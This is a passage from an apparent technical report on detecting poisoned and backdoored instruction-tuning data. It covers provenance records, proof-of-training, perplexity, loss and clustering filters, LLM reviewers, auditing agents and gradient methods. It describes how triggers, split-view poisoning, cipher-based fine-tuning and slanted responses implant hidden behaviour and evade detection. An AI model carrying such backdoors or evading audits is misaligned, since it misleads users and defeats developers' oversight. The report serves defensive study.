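Replacing the teacher model's answers with a trusted model's reduces their quality and takes computing time. A teacher is useful mainly when its answers contain knowledge that the trusted model lacks, and writing new answers loses that knowledge. Paraphrasing preserves more of it, but also preserves more of the poisoned content. Rewriting 52,000 short responses takes little computing time. For 114,000 reasoning traces of 3,000 tokens each, the trusted model would have to generate more than 340 million tokens, and a mistake in any rewritten step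 could invalidate a correct solution.

Rewriting can't help with on-policy distillation, where the teacher supplies no text. Fu and colleagues propose reducing the abnormal differences in its probabilities instead.

Rewriting also means that a bias in the trusted model's weights or system prompt could reach every record. Hidden preferences transfer most strongly when the student starts from the same parameters as the model that rewrote the data. This can happen when developers use an earlier version of their own model, which is the obvious choice for many because they know its history.

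## What can provenance records establish?

A developer who doesn't want to rewrite every response needs to know which pairs to distrust. A *provenance record* is a verifiable account of where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since, and it can sometimes identify those pairs. It can show that a file is unchanged, that a certain account submitted it, or that a certain model trained on it, but not that the content is trustworthy.

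### Hashes and the changing web

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common standard, produces a 64-character code for a file of any size. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. If a publisher lists the hash $h = H(x)$ of a file $x$, anyone who downloads a copy $x'$ can check whether $H(x') = h$. A match means the copy is identical to the file the publisher hashed.

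The best-known argument for hashing training data comes from image datasets. Collections such as LAION-400M contain captions and web addresses but no images, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Each user downloads the images from the original sites, perhaps years after the publisher collected the addresses. By then some of the sites' domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the same addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, called this *split-view poisoning* and calculated that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M would cost $60. They bought some expired domains, logged incoming requests, and found that people were still downloading even the oldest datasets they studied. They also replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M, and a model trained on that copy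 misclassified the targeted image in 60% of tests. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out a real attack of this kind.

After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, six datasets began to publish SHA-256 hashes of their images. Hashes help only if someone checks them. Two older datasets of faces already had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Checking hashes also rejects images with harmless changes, such as those a site has resized. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals.

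Most instruction datasets include their full text, so an expired domain isn't a danger to them. But a repository's owner can replace a file without changing its name, and so could an intruder like the one who broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A developer who recorded the hash of the version that reviewers approved would notice the change.

A hash can't reveal poisoning that happened before the publisher computed it. Wikipedia copies its articles for public download in a predictable order, so a vandal can edit an article minutes before it is copied. Volunteers may soon undo the edit, but it remains in the published copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, and every download would have matched the official hash.

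### Signatures, manifests and lineage

An attacker who controls a download page can replace both the file and the hash listed beside it. A *digital signature* lets users detect this. The publisher computes it from the file with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved exactly this file, but not that the signer was honest or that the key wasn't stolen. *Sentry* (2025) applies the format of *Sigstore*, a signing system for open-source software, to datasets and models. A signed statement lists each item with its hash, and a public log lets others verify the signature.

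A *manifest* lists all the parts of a dataset with their hashes. The developer can then combine the hashes into a single code. For four files with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$, it is

$$R = H\big(H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2)\,\|\,H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)\big),$$

where $\|$ means joining two codes end to end. Any change to any file changes $R$, so one signature on $R$ covers the whole dataset, and the same construction works for millions of records. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes systems that also include the preparation scripts, the training settings and the finished model's weights. If the developer keeps the manifest of every version, comparing two of them shows which records someone added, changed or deleted in between.

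A *lineage record* describes how one item came from others. For example, it might show that a script took 2,000 pairs from a repository and a model then paraphrased them. According to *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026), a system called in-toto links signed descriptions of such steps into a chain.

Some projects keep this information for every record. ShareLM is a browser extension that lets people donate their chatbot conversations to a public dataset. According to *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024), ShareLM stores each conversation with an anonymous user ID, the time, and the web address that identifies the model. An auditor could use those fields to find everything that one user donated or one model wrote.

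### A bad contributor in a mixture of four sources

Suppose the developer of a shopping assistant combines 20,000 pairs from contractors, 15,000 from a volunteer project, 10,000 from a public repository and 5,000 written by a model. Each record has a hash, a source, a contributor's account and a date. A rewritten record also has the hash of the original. A training log shows which version of the mixture each model was trained on. After release, the volunteer project reports that account 317 belongs to an employee of Brackwell's competitor.

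A search for account 317 finds 60 pairs, and the lineage records lead to another 25 that a model made by paraphrasing some of them. The dates show that the account submitted most of its pairs within an hour. Another new account submitted 30 pairs about kettles in the same hour, so the developer checks those as well.

The version history shows that the 60 pairs first appeared in version 4, so models trained on earlier versions did not see them. The log lists three models that used version 4 or later. One of the three has since generated training data for another product, so the model behind that product may also be affected. Deleting the pairs will keep them out of the next version of the dataset, but it won't change the four models.

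Now suppose that the merging script kept only the instructions and responses. If the volunteer project still has account 317's submissions, the developer can search for their exact text. That search finds the 60 original pairs but misses the 25 paraphrases, which could still be enough to poison a model, since ten poisoned pairs were enough for many of the attacks in PoisonForge. If the project has deleted the submissions, the developer might have to discard all 15,000 volunteer pairs, or the entire mixture if nobody can tell which pairs came from volunteers. Without a training log, the developer also can't tell which models were trained on the poisoned pairs and has to treat every model as suspect.

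A developer who has seen the model misbehave can also try to trace the behavior back to the training data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) poisoned 5% of a set of 5,000 Alpaca examples and trained models on the set. Starting from a prompt that set off the backdoor, its method used the models' internal activity to identify the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. The method requires a prompt that triggers the behavior, whereas a developer with good records needs only an account number.

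### What good records still miss

Substituted files, unlogged edits and sudden batches from one account all leave a mismatch or an odd pattern in the records. A dataset that was malicious from the start leaves neither. If Brackwell's competitor writes, signs and publishes slanted pairs, every hash and signature will be valid. The signature may later help identify the culprit, but only if the key is tied to a real person or company.

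An honest contributor who used a compromised teacher model would also pass every check. If someone later discovers the problem, a lineage record that names the teacher lets the developer find all of the teacher's output. But contributors supply these records themselves, and a signature on a false statement only proves who made it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a system for enforcing verifiable claims about how developers train and release models, and acknowledges that subtle backdoors may need separate tests.

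### How well publishers document instruction data

Most open datasets have nothing like the records in the Brackwell example. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the largest early audit, covered 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data containing 1,858 datasets. It concentrated on licenses, which are little help in detecting poisoning but indicate whether anyone kept track of where the data came from. More than 70% of the licenses on popular hosting sites were "unspecified". On Hugging Face, 66% of the licenses that the team checked were in a different category of permitted use from the one the dataset's author had chosen.

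Mahari and colleagues reduced the unspecified share from more than 72% to 30% by searching papers and repositories. Much of the missing information existed, but successive developers had not kept it with the data when they repackaged them. Mathematics datasets may be especially prone to such losses. In the family tree of datasets that Li and colleagues reconstructed, mathematics datasets had an average depth of 2.92 generations, compared with 1.05 for general-purpose datasets.

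Documentation still seems poor. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 152,246 models on Hugging Face, nearly all with at least one like. They could connect only 26% to an identifiable training dataset, even counting datasets listed for a model's ancestors. Of the models trained on datasets with a full license and copyright notice, only 27.59% preserved the notice. If developers so often drop a notice that the license requires them to keep, they probably lose optional details such as contributor IDs even more often.

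Other audits also found that dataset documentation is often missing. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found that only 39.35% of automatically generated component lists for Hugging Face models contained any information about datasets. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that very few datasets had more than half of the documentation it looked for.

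### Proving which data a model trained on

A perfect manifest doesn't prove that a model was trained on exactly the listed data. A dishonest developer could add 50 poisoned pairs and publish the manifest without them. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that lets a developer prove to an outsider which data produced a model. One of the paper's checks relies on the fact that a model temporarily overfits to examples it has just seen, so a copy saved during training should predict recent examples unusually well. This can confirm that the listed data were used. But as *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) points out, it doesn't rule out undeclared data, which is what matters most for a backdoor.

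In an older approach, *proof of learning*, the developer saves the model at intervals, along with the data used between saves. A verifier repeats some of the training steps and accepts the record if the resulting weights are close to the saved ones. The approach assumes that nobody can easily invent a second training history for the same model. According to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), a successful forgery would make it appear that the model both did and did not train on the same examples.

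*Zero-knowledge proofs* are mathematically stricter. The developer first publishes codes that commit them to particular data and weights, then proves that each training step followed from these, without revealing either. *VeriLoRA* (2025) does this for LoRA fine-tuning of models with billions of parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that LoRA is a natural place to start because it changes so few weights. Another system, ZkAudit, also lets an auditor request calculations on the hidden data, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). For example, an auditor might ask how many pairs mention Brackwell. The main drawback is the amount of computation required, and Liu and Sharma consider most of these methods too slow to be practical.

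Their own system, Witnesses, gives up some certainty for speed. At every training step, it adds a compact fingerprint of the weights and the data to a signed record. It then repeats a random selection of steps, usually 1%, to check that the declared data produce the recorded result. On a model with 2 billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19%. If undeclared data affect $k$ steps and the system repeats each step with probability $p$, the chance of catching at least one of them is

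$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a developer checks $p = 1\%$ of the steps in a training run, the chance of catching at least one affected step is 92% when 250 are affected but only about 40% when 50 are. Many fine-tuning attacks need no more than 50 examples, so a developer should check a larger share of a fine-tuning run. At $p = 10\%$, the chance of catching at least one of 50 affected steps is over 99%.

Witnesses can also show whether a particular example was used in training, which would help a customer who had heard about account 317. The method's weakest point is probably its fast version's assumption that a dishonest developer can't tamper with a disguised program running on the developer's own computers.

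If no such record exists, outsiders can try *membership inference*, which looks for statistical signs that a model has seen a text before. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can't prove that the model trained on the text. A convincing test needs a known false positive rate, and the outsider would need a version of the model that had not trained on the text to measure it. Data owners can avoid this problem by planting random strings in their data before publishing it. They can then compare the model's response to those strings with its response to others they generated but never published. A volunteer project could use this method to find out which models had trained on its data.

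### Official guidance and law

On May 22, 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued *AI Data Security*, which recommends keeping a signed record of changes that people can add to but not alter. The original data should be signed, and anyone who revises them should sign the new version. The signing recommendation explicitly covers data for fine-tuning and for training on human feedback. Developers should also check the database's certificate before each training run and abort the run if the check fails.

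The guidance is sensible about tampering but weaker on backdoors. It suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them, but unrelated clean data did little to stop the attacks that Souly and colleagues tested. It also advises customers to ask suppliers to certify that their data contain no known compromised material, but a supplier that has not found the poisoned examples can honestly certify this.

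*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides a taxonomy of attacks and standard terms for them, including poisoning. NIST published it in March 2025 and describes it as voluntary guidance.

The EU's AI Act is binding. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have appropriate measures against data poisoning, but it doesn't prescribe hashes or signatures. This requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed it. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment was published on July 24. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. A shopping assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

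Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers of models already on the market then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office gained its full enforcement role on August 2, 2026, a date the amendment left unchanged, according to ComplexDiscovery. Under the Act's preamble, the summary should be broad, such as a list of the main data collections, rather than technically detailed. Such a summary might mention the volunteer project, but it wouldn't show that account 317 had contributed 60 pairs.

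## Can reading and scoring the dataset find the poisoned examples?

In the Brackwell example, the developer found account 317's pairs because the volunteer project reported the account. Without such a report, an auditor has to search the text of the pairs for signs of poisoning. Every search method relies on an assumption about how poisoned pairs differ from clean ones, for example that they contain a strange word or repeat the same sentence. A method can find nearly all of the poisoned pairs that fit its assumption and none of the others, so published detection rates range from 0% to almost 100%.

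### Human reviewers

People who read pairs one at a time are most likely to notice a response that doesn't match its instruction. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) expect reviewers to catch poisoned examples more easily when the labels are wrong. Their experiments with customer and film reviews suggest that attackers need more examples if they keep the labels correct. Twenty poisoned examples with wrong labels produced a backdoor that worked every time, while the researchers used 181 with correct labels, or 5% of the positive reviews, to get a similar result.

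The trigger's position also matters. A phrase at the end of every poisoned review is easy to spot, and it worked in 99% of tests. When the phrase appeared at a random place in each review, it worked in 64%. On a different collection of film reviews, the same change lowered the success rate from 73% to 17%.

There is little evidence on how often reviewers find poisoned examples. Wan and colleagues write that human annotators will miss correctly labelled poison, but didn't test this with people. Yan and colleagues found slanted answers hard to recognize, but didn't measure a detection rate.

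Reading is also slow. At 30 seconds a pair, one person would need about 430 hours to read the 52,000 pairs in Alpaca, and a random sample small enough to read can easily miss a few dozen poisoned pairs. Sorting the pairs by subject first would probably help, because most readers would become suspicious if they saw twenty mildly negative answers about Brackwell kettles in a row.

### Words that go with one answer

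A program can count every word in the dataset. Raghuram and colleagues describe a check for datasets in which each response is one of a few labels, such as "positive" and "negative". For each word $w$ and each label $y_t$ that an attacker might want, the check compares how common the word is in examples with that label and in all the others:

$$\text{score}(w; y_t) = \log \frac{P(w \mid y = y_t)}{P(w \mid y \neq y_t)}.$$

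It then inserts the highest-scoring words, perhaps 100 of them, into examples with a different label. If one word makes the trained model switch to $y_t$ nearly every time, that word is probably a trigger. This second step is important because many harmless words, such as "delightful", also appear mostly in positive reviews. It also requires a model trained on the suspect data.

In the main test, the poisoned examples were positive film reviews followed by the word "Seriously". This trigger scored 2.71, the highest of any word, and the next highest score was 2.34. Inserting the trigger into the negative training reviews made an 80-million-parameter model classify 91% of them as positive, far more than any other leading candidate. The trigger's score was still unusually high when only 1% of the positive reviews contained it.

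An attacker can weaken this signal by varying the trigger. Raghuram and colleagues trained a model on the phrase "Give your honest opinion." and found that the backdoor worked almost as well when "truthful" or "sincere" replaced "honest". An attacker could therefore use several synonyms across the poisoned examples so that none is very frequent. The researchers had to lower the threshold and test more candidates when the poisoned examples used synonyms or wrong labels. With wrong labels, this was probably because so few examples contain the trigger.

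The larger obstacle is that the responses in most instruction data aren't labels. An auditor could have a model rate the tone of every response, then look for words that occur mainly in the negative ones. "Brackwell" might rank high on that list, but so would the name of any company that actually makes bad kettles.

### Improbable and unusual text

*Perplexity* measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, it is

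$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p(w_k \mid w_{<k})\right).$$

Perplexity filters rely on triggers making the text read oddly. ONION, a 2021 method, removes each word in turn and checks whether the perplexity of the remaining text falls. It should fall sharply when the removed word is a stray token such as "cf".

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, tested ONION on translation and question-answering data. It flagged every example with a rare-word trigger, but also 58.7% to 85.4% of the clean examples. They set its threshold to zero, as its developers recommend for an unknown dataset, and many ordinary sentences contain a word whose removal makes the rest more predictable. They consider ONION ineffective against triggers made of common words or a grammatical structure.

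BenchDoor, an October 2026 attack, hides poisoned examples in data that raise a benchmark score. Wu and colleagues computed the perplexity of whole inputs with GPT-2 and treated high values as suspicious, but the poisoned inputs had lower median perplexity than the clean ones in all three datasets. The difference was largest for social media posts, where the median was 59 for poisoned inputs and 233 for clean ones. The trigger there was the subject of artificial intelligence, and posts about it may have been written in more standard English than the average post.

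Wu and colleagues summarize each test with the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means every poisoned example scores lower than every clean one. For perplexity, the AUROC was 0.414, 0.098 and 0.084 on the three datasets. When the perplexity filter could flag at most 5% of the clean examples, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in the other two.

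*Anomaly detectors* are more general. They learn what typical text in a dataset looks like and flag whatever differs most. In September 2026, Furukawa and Oprea tested three on a mix of 5,040 clean mathematics examples and the 100 poisoned examples that make a model reveal other contributors' questions. They applied each detector to the instructions, the responses and both together, and had a language model judge the complete pairs.

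Five of these ten configurations found no poisoned examples. The best configuration applied a detector called CVDD to the responses. It found 38.8% of the poisoned examples, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Another detector, applied to the instructions, found 40%, but 98% of the examples it flagged were clean.

These poisoned examples were well-written mathematics, so they had few anomalies for a detector to find. Their responses were questions, as the instructions required, whereas the ordinary responses were solutions. That may be why the only detector with much success used the responses alone.

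### Responses that repeat

If an attacker wants the model to produce a particular sentence, that sentence probably appears in many poisoned responses. Chen and colleagues' RFTC method looks for this repetition in two stages.

In the first stage, a small *reference model* (here one that does the same task and hasn't learned the same backdoor) answers every instruction. The method splits the dataset's response $y$ into sentences $y_1, \dots, y_m$ and compares each with the reference answer $\hat{y}$. It keeps the worst match:

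$$\text{confidence}(x, y) = \min_{j} P_2(y_j, \hat{y}),$$

where $P_2$ is the percentage of two-word sequences in the sentence that also occur in the reference answer. Taking the minimum prevents a long, correct translation from hiding one added sentence. Pairs with a confidence below 10 go on to the second stage, which groups their responses by vocabulary. Responses that share a malicious sentence should form a tight cluster, while responses that merely differ from the reference answer should be scattered. The method keeps the loosest cluster and discards the others.

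The test data contained correct answers followed by a fixed sentence such as "Get out of my way!" The triggers were rare words, pairs of interjections or a certain sentence structure. Across the main tests, RFTC removed 95.9% to 99.8% of the poisoned examples and no clean ones. Backdoors that had worked in 80% to 99% of tests stopped working entirely after the developers retrained on the filtered data.

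Neither stage was sufficient alone. The first flagged 11% to 15% of the clean examples, because a correct translation can use different words. The second flagged 23% to 44% of the clean examples when only 1% of the data was poisoned. Using both stages together eliminated the false alarms, but in one test at that poisoning rate, RFTC caught only 65.4% of the poisoned examples. The reference model didn't have to be good, since one with 9 million parameters did almost as well in the first stage as one with 610 million.

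For comparison, Chen and colleagues tried to destroy the triggers by translating every instruction into another language and back. In one dataset this removed 98.7% of the interjection triggers, but the backdoor still worked in 72.4% of tests. The malicious sentence was still in the responses, and the model could learn to associate it with whatever traces of the trigger survived.

RFTC is less reliable on datasets with no poison. On three such datasets, it flagged 4.74%, 0.04% and 9.42% of the examples. These false positives occur because RFTC treats every cluster except the loosest as poisoned. An auditor who doesn't know that a dataset is poisoned should read a few examples from each cluster before drawing any conclusion.

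The method suits payloads such as the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or the video link in the AutoPoison experiments, but it is much less suited to slanted opinions. Two honest answers to "Which kettle should I buy?" may have few phrases in common, so the first stage would flag a large share of the clean pairs. The second stage might not group the Brackwell answers, because they needn't share a sentence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing open-ended answers with a reference is an unsolved problem.

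### Responses with a high loss

Training minimizes the sum of every pair's *loss*, which is high when the model gives the response a low probability. A negative review labelled "positive" should have a high loss, because the label contradicts what the model has learned from other reviews. Wan and colleagues used loss to filter their James Bond data, which included 100 wrongly labelled examples. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the data for two *epochs* (passes through the dataset), then ranked all the training examples by loss.

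Removing half of the 100 poisoned examples required deleting the 6.3% of the training set with the highest loss. The set had about 5,000 examples, so this deleted roughly 265 clean examples along with the 50 poisoned ones. A model retrained on the rest misjudged 35.2% of negative texts about Bond, compared with 92.8% for a model trained with all the poisoned examples. The retrained model's accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 3 points.

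The result depended heavily on how long the model had trained on the data before its loss was measured. Removing half of the poisoned examples required deleting 22.4% of the dataset when the model hadn't yet trained on it. After six epochs of training, it required deleting 53.2%, which is slightly worse than deleting examples at random.

A low loss on the poisoned pairs is nearly the same thing as a working backdoor, since both mean that the model has learned to give the attacker's response when it sees the trigger. Before training, the model predicts many clean responses badly too, so the poison doesn't stand out. After long training, it predicts the poisoned responses as well as the clean ones. The filter works only in between, when the model has learned most of the clean data but not yet the poison. In the James Bond experiments, two epochs fell within that period, since the backdoor worked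 in only 21.4% of tests.

Wu and colleagues also measured loss after two epochs, but in BenchDoor the poisoned examples had lower loss than the clean ones. The AUROC was 0.029 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.000 for both the social media posts and the requests that sound dangerous. In those two datasets, every poisoned example they checked had a lower loss than every clean one.

Since the number of epochs was the same, the difference probably comes from how the attackers made the poison. The James Bond examples were strongly negative texts with a positive label, so the model had to learn a label that contradicted the text. BenchDoor's examples followed rules that are easy to learn. For example, posts about artificial intelligence always had the label "negative", and questions about preventing self-harm always got a refusal. To label a clean post, the model has to work out the writer's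 mood, and a clean answer to a sensitive question can take many forms, but a refusal nearly always starts the same way. By the end of the second epoch, the models had probably learned the poison better than the clean data. An epoch is also an imprecise measure of training, because one pass through a larger dataset or at a higher learning rate changes a model more.

Wu and colleagues suggest that filtering in the opposite direction, treating low loss as suspicious, might help. The same measurements would then give AUROC values of 0.971, 1 and 1. But the auditor would have to know which kind of poison to expect, because on the James Bond data after two epochs, a low-loss filter would delete mostly clean examples. Deleting the examples with the highest and lowest loss would cover both cases but remove roughly twice as much clean data.

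Neither direction looks promising for the Brackwell pairs. The loss of a long answer depends on hundreds of ordinary words, and a slightly unfair tone changes only a few of them. An example's gradient, which describes how training on it would change the model's weights, contains more information than its loss.

### Review by a language model

A language model can read the whole dataset and, unlike the filters above, judge whether a response is a good answer. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every response in their poisoned versions of Alpaca from 0 to 5, and kept only the highly rated pairs. They expected poisoned pairs to score low because each response was written for a longer instruction than the one it is paired with.

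Each dataset had 52,002 pairs, of which 520 (1%) were poisoned. The table shows what was left after filtering. The counts are calculated from the sizes and percentages that Yan and colleagues report.

| Purpose of the poison | Poisoned pairs left | Share of poison removed | Poison as a share of the filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about OpenAI | 3 | 99% | 0.03% |
| Inserted line in Python code | 6 | 99% | 0.07% |
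| Positive about OpenAI | 12 | 98% | 0.13% |
| Negative about Joe Biden | 14 | 97% | 0.15% |
| Negative about abortion | 64 | 88% | 0.70% |
| Positive about abortion | 83 | 84% | 0.90% |
| Positive about Joe Biden | 106 | 80% | 1.14% |

In the first four cases, the trained model behaved about as it would have without any poison. In the other three, the filter weakened the attack but didn't stop it.

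The filter also discarded about 82% of the clean pairs, so these removal rates overstate how well it works. Deleting the same number of pairs at random would have removed about 82% of the poison. The filter did slightly worse than that on the positive answers about Biden, so the poisoned share of the dataset rose. It did only a little better than random deletion on the poisoned examples about abortion.

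The failures make sense because many of the poisoned responses probably had no obvious defect. An unmodified Alpaca already gave positive answers to 82.5% of the questions about Biden, so a slightly more positive response looks normal. When asked for negative answers about abortion, the teacher model gave them only 34% of the time, compared with 11.5% without the request, so many of those "poisoned" pairs were probably ordinary answers. Asking for positive answers raised their share from 40.5% to 83.5%, but a favorable answer on a disputed moral question isn't necessarily inaccurate, so ChatGPT may have had little reason to mark it down. A stray line of code or an unprompted attack on OpenAI is a more obvious defect.

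Losing so much clean data can be acceptable. Yan and colleagues took the rating prompt and threshold from AlpaGasus, a project that used them to train a better model on less data. A developer who already planned to keep only the best fifth of a dataset gets this protection without losing any data they wanted, but one who needs the rest, for example because it covers rare subjects, would lose useful data.

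The language model that Furukawa and Oprea used had a longer list of criteria, including safety, privacy and whether the response addressed the instruction. It found only 4.1% of the poisoned examples, and fewer than one in fifty of the examples it flagged were poisoned. The poisoned responses answered their instructions competently, so a reviewer looking for poor quality had no reason to reject them. Even detailed knowledge of an attack may not be enough. Phantom Transfer survived all eleven dataset-level defenses that Draganov and colleagues tried, and audits of the trained models often missed its conditional form.

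### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that a filter catches 90% of poisoned pairs and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, which would be a good result by the standards of these tests. An auditor applies it to 52,000 pairs, 52 of which are poisoned. The share of alarms that are correct, the filter's *precision*, is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f},$$

where $\pi$ is the poisoned share, $t$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate. Here $\pi = 0.001$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$. The filter flags about 47 poisoned pairs and 2,597 clean ones, so its precision is under 2%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

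The auditor can't even tell from the number of alarms whether the dataset is poisoned. The filter would flag about 2,600 pairs in a clean dataset, and chance would typically shift that number by about 50 in either direction. The poisoned dataset produces 2,644 alarms, well within the normal range.

Such a filter can still be useful, depending on how the developer handles the flagged pairs. Deleting them all would remove 5% of the dataset and leave about five poisoned pairs, probably too few for most of the attacks researchers have tested. Reading them all would take about 22 hours at 30 seconds each, instead of 430 for the whole dataset. But a flag on a single pair is almost no evidence against the person who contributed it. The evidence is stronger when the flagged pairs have something else in common, such as an account or a subject.

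Many published tests avoid this problem because they use far more poison. RFTC's datasets were 1% to 5% poisoned, and Furukawa and Oprea's were about 2% poisoned. Wu and colleagues compared poisoned examples with an equal number of clean ones. The even split doesn't affect their AUROC values, but the tests don't show how many false alarms an auditor would face in a real dataset.

### Agents that examine the data and the model together

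All the methods so far score a dataset by fixed rules. An *auditing agent* is a language model that can use tools and decides for itself what to examine next. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built one for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, could read individual training records, get a summary of the entire dataset, and run Python code. It could also question the model before and after fine-tuning and test both versions on 330 harmful requests. It ended each audit by giving the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

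The researchers tested the agent on eight malicious fine-tuning jobs and five harmless ones, auditing each 20 times. The malicious jobs were meant to make OpenAI's models comply with harmful requests or become broadly misaligned, and no individual training record was harmful enough for a standard content filter to stop. The table shows how many audits of malicious jobs the agent flagged when the threshold was set to allow either no false alarms or false alarms in 1% of the audits of harmless jobs.

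| What the agent could use | Detected with no false alarms | Detected with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Training records | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Records and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| Records, questions and a summary of the dataset | 41.9% | 43.7% |
| Records, questions and harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |

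Questioning the models without seeing the data was almost useless, since most of these attacks stay hidden until a prompt takes the right form. The agent can learn from the records which form to try. In one job, it noticed that insecure code appeared only after a certain marker word, put that word in front of harmful requests, and found that the fine-tuned model complied. In another, it learned a cipher from three training examples, wrote a dangerous question in it, and decoded the answer.

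Reading a few records at random didn't reveal an attack in which 1% of the dataset was malicious. The summary tool did, because it had other models read every record in batches and report anything unusual. The agent was worst at detecting the job that used lists of numbers written by a misaligned teacher. When it did flag that job, it often did so for the doubtful reason that the instruction to reply with "just the numbers" seemed like an attempt to get around the model's safeguards.

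More tools didn't always improve the results, and small changes in the setup could change the figures a lot. When the agent had every tool except Python, it detected only 4.2% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. Each set of tools was tested on only 100 harmless audits, so 1% means a single false alarm, and one harmless job with an unusually high score can raise the threshold enough that the agent misses most attacks. Those 100 audits also covered only five jobs, a small sample for predicting how often the agent would accuse ordinary customers.

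Some of the false alarms were partly justified. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very coherent. Training on the ordinary Alpaca data can also weaken a model's safeguards. Egler and colleagues point out that a skilled agent can eventually get a harmful answer out of even a harmless model.

Pooling several audits improved detection considerably. A second agent read the reports of ten audits and could investigate further before giving its own score. Using only the records and questions, it detected 49.4% of the attacks with no false alarms, while a single audit with the same tools detected 5.6%. Individual agents tend to fixate on a few examples, and reading ten reports seems to correct for that.

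Precision is still a problem. If one fine-tuning job in a thousand is malicious, an agent that detects 56.2% of attacks with 1% false alarms will be right in only about one of every nineteen alarms. But unlike a high perplexity score, each alarm comes with a written explanation and often a prompt that demonstrates the harmful behavior, so a person can check it in minutes.

Egler and colleagues expect that their agent may miss poisoned examples with correct labels and triggers that depend on meaning. An attacker could also add records to tell the agent that the dataset is safe, although the researchers' own attempts to distract it failed. Models newer than Claude Sonnet 4 may do better on all of this, since much of the agent's success came from working out the attack from examples.

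The agent also had instructions to look for dangerous behavior, and an unfair paragraph about a kettle isn't dangerous. To find the Brackwell backdoor, an auditor would have to ask the agent to do something different, such as list every company in the dataset and compare what both models write about each. That would be tedious but feasible, because the dataset limits the number of companies to check.

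## Can the way a model learns from an example give it away?

Text-based filters tend to miss a slightly unfair answer about a Brackwell kettle. But training on that answer has to change the model somehow, or the attack wouldn't work. An auditor can run each pair through a model and measure how training on it would change the model.

The *gradient* describes that change. It contains one number for each of the model's weights, measuring how fast the loss on the training data would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers normally compute the gradient for a whole batch of pairs at once, which hides what any single pair contributes. A *per-example gradient* is computed from one pair alone. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it contains 7 billion numbers, so a detection method has to reduce them to something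 an auditor can compare.

### How widely a gradient spreads

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduces each gradient to a single score. It uses only the gradient for the model's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This layer's weights form a large matrix, so the gradient $G$ is a matrix too. GradSentry keeps only the first eighth of its rows and columns to save time.

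*Singular value decomposition* then splits $G$ into a sum of simple patterns. Each has a strength $\sigma_j$, called a singular value. GradSentry finds the 16 largest and divides each by their total, which gives shares $p_1, \dots, p_{16}$ that add up to 1. The score is the normalized entropy of these shares:

$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j.$$

It is 0 if one pattern accounts for the whole gradient, 0.25 if two patterns share it equally, and 1 if all 16 do.

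To choose a threshold, GradSentry draws a smoothed histogram of the scores for the whole dataset. If there are two peaks, it sets the threshold at the lowest point between them and discards every pair that scores higher. If there is no clear second peak, it sets the threshold at 0.7. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned pairs to score higher because the model learns both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and payload from each one.

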